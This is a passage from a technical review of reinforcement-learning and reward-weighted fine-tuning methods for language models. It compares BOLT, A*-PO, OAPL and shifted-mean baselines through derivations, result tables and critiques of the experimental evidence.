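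Neither more passes over the data nor a lower temperature can add a missing response to S, because lowering the temperature only changes the weights of the responses already there. Drawing more samples from π_0 can add one, but if π_0 succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it takes about 3,000 samples to find a success with 95 per cent probability.

Sampling again from the improved model may require fewer samples. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, a sequence of exact rounds is more likely to find a good response than sampling only from π_0. With an initial success rate of 1 per cent and β = 1, four rounds of four samples find at least one success 69 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for 16 samples from π_0. But the proof assumes that each round reaches its target exactly, which is impossible without already having the successful samples that the rounds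 are meant to find. If the first round's samples all fail, any improvement on that prompt must come from training on other prompts, through shared parameters.

### Raw and exponentiated rewards

Shu and colleagues tested one round of this training in a method called BOLT. It samples eight responses to each GSM8K problem from the starting model, computes normalised exponential weights, and fine-tunes on the weighted responses for several epochs. One baseline used the same sampling policy but weighted each response by its raw reward. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B after training, and the training time for MATH, a set of competition problems.

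| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Hours on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.7 | 55.8 | – |
| VAR | 88.6 | 60.2 | 12.8 |
| Raw reward as weight | 89.2 | 58.4 | 14.3 |
| BOLT | 90.7 | 62.0 | 13.8 |
| GRPO | 90.0 | 61.4 | 55.7 |

BOLT matched GRPO in a quarter of the time on MATH, but the reported time may not include generating and scoring the responses, which BOLT does before optimisation starts. All the figures come from single runs. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as BOLT's lead over GRPO.

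The comparison with raw rewards also changes both the exponential and the total weight of each prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, raw weighting counts each prompt in proportion to its success rate, while BOLT gives every prompt the same total weight. The 3.6-point gain on MATH could therefore come from weighting prompts equally rather than from the exponential, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their runs do not separate the two.

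Refreshing the samples raised BOLT's best score by a further 1.0 to 1.7 points in four tests, three on GSM8K and one on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The theory predicts an improvement, but the refreshed runs and the single round had different sampling budgets.

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) also weight by the raw reward in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. They justify this with the lower bound on expected reward described earlier, which doesn't require exponentiating the reward. The target distribution is proportional to π_0(y|x) r(x,y), which favours good responses only mildly. A conversation with a score of 0.7 has 1.4 times the weight of one with 0.5, whereas exponential weights at β = 0.1 would give it 7.4 times the weight. A second version standardises the rewards of three conversations about the same task, so conversations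 with below-average rewards have negative weights and the lower bound no longer holds.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on simulated three-step conversations about questions from six datasets, usually in one pass over the data. GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was this score divided by ten. The table shows results on two datasets when the prompt asks for written reasoning. STaR-GATE fine-tunes only on the highest-scoring conversations.

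| Method | ARC: accuracy | ARC: score | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.7% | 6.47 | 27.7% | 5.87 |
| STaR-GATE | 69.9% | 6.67 | 60.0% | 5.34 |
| DPO at each step | 64.0% | 5.46 | 63.9% | 4.94 |
| Raw reward | 78.9% | 7.12 | 71.0% | 5.59 |
| Standardised reward | 79.9% | 7.19 | 70.3% | 5.59 |

Standardised rewards gave the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. On MMLU, both reward-weighted models more than doubled the starting model's accuracy but scored lower than it on the quantity that training was meant to raise. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from stating the final answer in the expected form. Mukherjee and colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned on all the conversations with equal weights, which would have shown how much the rewards contributed.

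### A squared penalty on the log-ratio

Sakhi and colleagues keep the weighted log-likelihood but penalise large changes in the probability of each sampled response. With the advantage A_i = r_i − b for some baseline b, each response contributes

A_i log π_θ(y_i|x) − (β/2) ( log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_0(y_i|x) ) )²

Completing the square turns this into

−(1/(2β)) ( β log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_0(y_i|x) ) − A_i )² + terms without θ

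Maximising the penalised likelihood is therefore the same as a least-squares regression of the log-ratio on the advantage. The coefficient on ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) is A_i − β log(π_θ/π_0). It starts at A_i and reaches zero at a finite log-ratio, so repeated passes no longer raise or lower a response's probability without limit. The old probability appears only inside a logarithm, not as a factor multiplying the gradient.

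QRPO uses this loss with quantile rewards. For ordinary rewards, the exact baseline is β log Z(x), with which the reward-tilted target has zero loss, whichever model wrote the samples. Since Z(x) is unknown, two recent methods replace it with a group average, which gives the *log-mean-exp* baseline

b̂ = β log( (1/K) Σ_j exp(r_j/β) )

Like the risk-seeking objective of RS-GRPO, it is close to the highest reward at low β and to the mean at high β.

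*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, A*-PO. It first samples eight responses to each training prompt from a fixed reference model to estimate the baselines. Training then needs only one new response per prompt at each step. With a 7B model on MATH, A*-PO took 11.0 hours, compared with 20.2 for GRPO, and scored 76.2 against 73.2 on held-out problems. The two methods scored about the same with the 1.5B and 3B models. GRPO used only two responses per prompt, far fewer than usual.

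With OAPL, Ritter and colleagues adapted the loss to old samples. A lagging copy of the model generates the responses and serves as π_0. After a fixed number of training steps, the program updates this copy to the current parameters and discards the old samples, so each baseline comes from a single sampling policy.

### How the baseline changes the target

Adding a constant c to every advantage changes the average update when the samples come from π_0, though it would not in a policy gradient on fresh samples. The change adds c times the average log-likelihood of π_0's responses to the objective, which equals −c KL(π_0, π_θ) up to a term that does not depend on θ. Lowering the baseline raises every advantage, so it holds the model closer to π_0.

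Sakhi and colleagues derive the resulting target. Let t be the ratio π(y|x)/π_0(y|x), whose average over π_0 must be one. With a Lagrange multiplier βν for this constraint, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

log t + ν t = A/β

The solution uses the *Lambert W function*, defined by W(z) exp(W(z)) = z:

t = W( ν exp(A/β) ) / ν

For large z, W(z) grows roughly like log z, so with a positive ν, t grows much more slowly than exp(A/β).

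The sign of ν depends on M, the average of exp(A/β) over π_0, which equals Z(x) exp(−b/β). If M is exactly 1, ν is zero and the target is the usual exponential one. If M is greater than 1, ν is positive. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another gives

log(t_1/t_2) = (A_1 − A_2)/β − ν (t_1 − t_2)

so a positive ν narrows the gap between good and bad responses. Sakhi and colleagues call this implicit pessimism, since the policy commits less to the highest observed rewards. If M is less than 1, ν is negative and the gap widens. The target also becomes more sensitive to errors, because t changes with A/β at a rate of t/(1 + νt), whose denominator can approach zero.

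The next table applies these formulas to the problem that the model solves one time in ten, with β = 0.25 and a baseline that is the same for every sample.

| Baseline | b | M | ν | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.02 | 88% |
| Exact, β log Z(x) | 0.46 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| Mean reward | 0.10 | 4.3 | 0.39 | 51% |
| Mean reward minus β | −0.15 | 11.6 | 1.12 | 31% |

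Sakhi and colleagues propose the baseline in the last row. It makes the advantage r_i − r̄ + β, and they prove that ν is then always at least 1. It needs no second temperature. However, the table shows that it weakens the update considerably at a given β, so it has to run at a lower temperature to improve the model as much. At β = 0.1, its target success rate is 56 per cent, compared with 99.96 per cent for the exponential target.

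### Finite groups and two temperatures

The log-mean-exp baseline is biased downward in finite groups, because the average of a logarithm is below the logarithm of the average. For the one-in-ten problem with K = 4, b̂ averages 0.24 instead of 0.46. Sakhi and colleagues show that M is less than 1 because each response affects its own baseline, although one might expect from the table that such a low baseline would make the target cautious. A group that contains a success has a much higher b̂, so the baseline averages 0.71 for successes and 0.19 for failures.

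The regression fits each response's average advantage across groups, which is 0.29 for a success and −0.19 for a failure. This gives M = 0.74, ν = −0.10 and a target success rate of 55 per cent. An exponential target with the same average advantages would have a success rate of 42 per cent, so the negative ν makes the policy more aggressive. The 55 per cent rate is still well below the intended 86 per cent, because the group baseline has shrunk the difference between a success and a failure from 1 to 0.47. The greater danger is sensitivity to errors in the advantages. With ν held fixed, a small error in a success's advantage has 2.3 times the proportional effect on t that it would have at ν = 0.

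Both A*-PO and OAPL depart from their derivations by using different temperatures in the baseline and the regression. Brantley and colleagues set the baseline's temperature to 0.5 for a smoother estimate, and the regression's to 0.001 to let the model move further from the reference. Sakhi and colleagues explain that this helps because a high baseline temperature brings b̂ close to the group's mean reward, which makes M greater than 1 unless all the rewards are equal.

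The coefficients of the first update show the effect more directly. For the four programs and a regression temperature of 0.001, they are:

| Reward | Baseline temperature 0.001 | Baseline temperature 0.5 | Mean reward minus β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.446 | 0.626 |
| 0.5 | −0.499 | −0.054 | 0.126 |
| 0 | −0.999 | −0.554 | −0.374 |
| 0 | −0.999 | −0.554 | −0.374 |

With a single low temperature, the baseline almost equals the best reward in the group. The update hardly raises the probability of the best program and mostly lowers that of the others, and the probability they lose can go to responses outside the group. This may explain the instability at low β at least as well as the sign of ν does. In the last column, a shift of β = 0.001 is also negligible compared with the effect of using the mean.

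### Experiments with lagging samples

Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with OAPL, using two temperatures and updating the sampling policy every 50 steps. GRPO's samples were at most one step old, and its loss included ratios to correct for the mismatch between the programs that generated samples and trained the model. OAPL was nevertheless more accurate on three sets of competition problems, with one, five or ten attempts. The entropy of its responses did not collapse, unlike GRPO's. Training also remained stable with updates to the sampling policy only every 100 steps.

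For programming, Ritter and colleagues used two rounds of data, with a lag of about 400 gradient steps in the first. They dropped every prompt for which all eight responses failed, which avoided the coverage problem without solving it. The resulting 14B model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. It used about 200,000 generated responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so the saving in samples is clearer than any difference in accuracy. *KARL* (2026) applied OAPL to large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and reports stable training without the extra corrections that others had added to GRPO for such models.

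Sakhi and colleagues compared OAPL against their shifted mean on Qwen3-8B, using groups of four responses of up to 4,096 tokens each. The two versions differed only in the advantage.

| Test | Settings | OAPL, one temperature | Shifted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation, at a lag of 32 steps | β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 | Entropy collapsed and accuracy fell at low β | Stable at all three |
| Lag | 32, 128 and 256 steps | Entropy collapsed or grew erratically, depending on the lag | Reasonable entropy and higher accuracy |

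This comparison used OAPL with the same temperature for the baseline and the regression, unlike the version that Ritter and colleagues ran successfully at longer lags. The experiment therefore supports the warning against a single low temperature, but it does not show that the shifted mean beats OAPL as people use it. It also did not include a run with the plain group mean, so it does not show whether the shift itself matters.

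### Resetting the reference

OAPL moves its reference forward whenever it updates the sampling policy, while A*-PO keeps the original model as its reference throughout. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to prefer moving the reference in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure a model's coverage by how often it writes an optimal response, and prove that the basic policy gradient can destroy good coverage even as expected reward rises at every step.

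Their construction has one prompt and a separate parameter for each response. The starting model produces the optimal response at least one time in six, so a handful of samples would find it. But gradient ascent first shifts probability to other responses, and the optimal one becomes exponentially rare. It then contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so recovery takes exponentially many steps as the permitted error shrinks. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so noise does not cause this. The example by Jiang and colleagues, in which a mediocre answer displaces a rare better one, has the same cause.

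A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to end up near the highest reward, and a weak penalty only pulls back strongly once the optimal response has almost disappeared. Resetting the reference to the latest model resolves this conflict. Each round can use a high β and stay close to its reference, while the improvements accumulate over rounds. If every round reached its target exactly, the shortfall in expected reward after n rounds would be at most

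(β/n) log C

where C is the average over prompts of one divided by the starting model's probability of an optimal response. With C = 6 and β = 1, a hundred rounds bring the shortfall below 0.02. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same rate holds when each round comes close enough to its target, and that on most prompts the model then keeps at least half of its original probability of an optimal response.

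They extend the guarantee to regression losses on samples from the reference. With the mean reward as the baseline, the loss equals an unbiased squared error plus

β² KL(π_0, π_θ)²

averaged over prompts. Huang and colleagues treat this extra term as a bias to control with a higher β, whereas Sakhi and colleagues see the same pull towards π_0 as useful caution. The log-mean-exp baseline avoids the term but needs larger groups. In their bounds, it takes fewer gradient steps than the mean baseline by a factor of √ε, where ε is the permitted error, but more samples by a factor of 1/√ε. Regressing on the difference between two responses to the same prompt removes the baseline altogether.

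The full guarantees cover only models that learn a linear function of fixed features, with each response treated as a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens. They also require each round to fit its target accurately before the next reset. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, often with no KL penalty.
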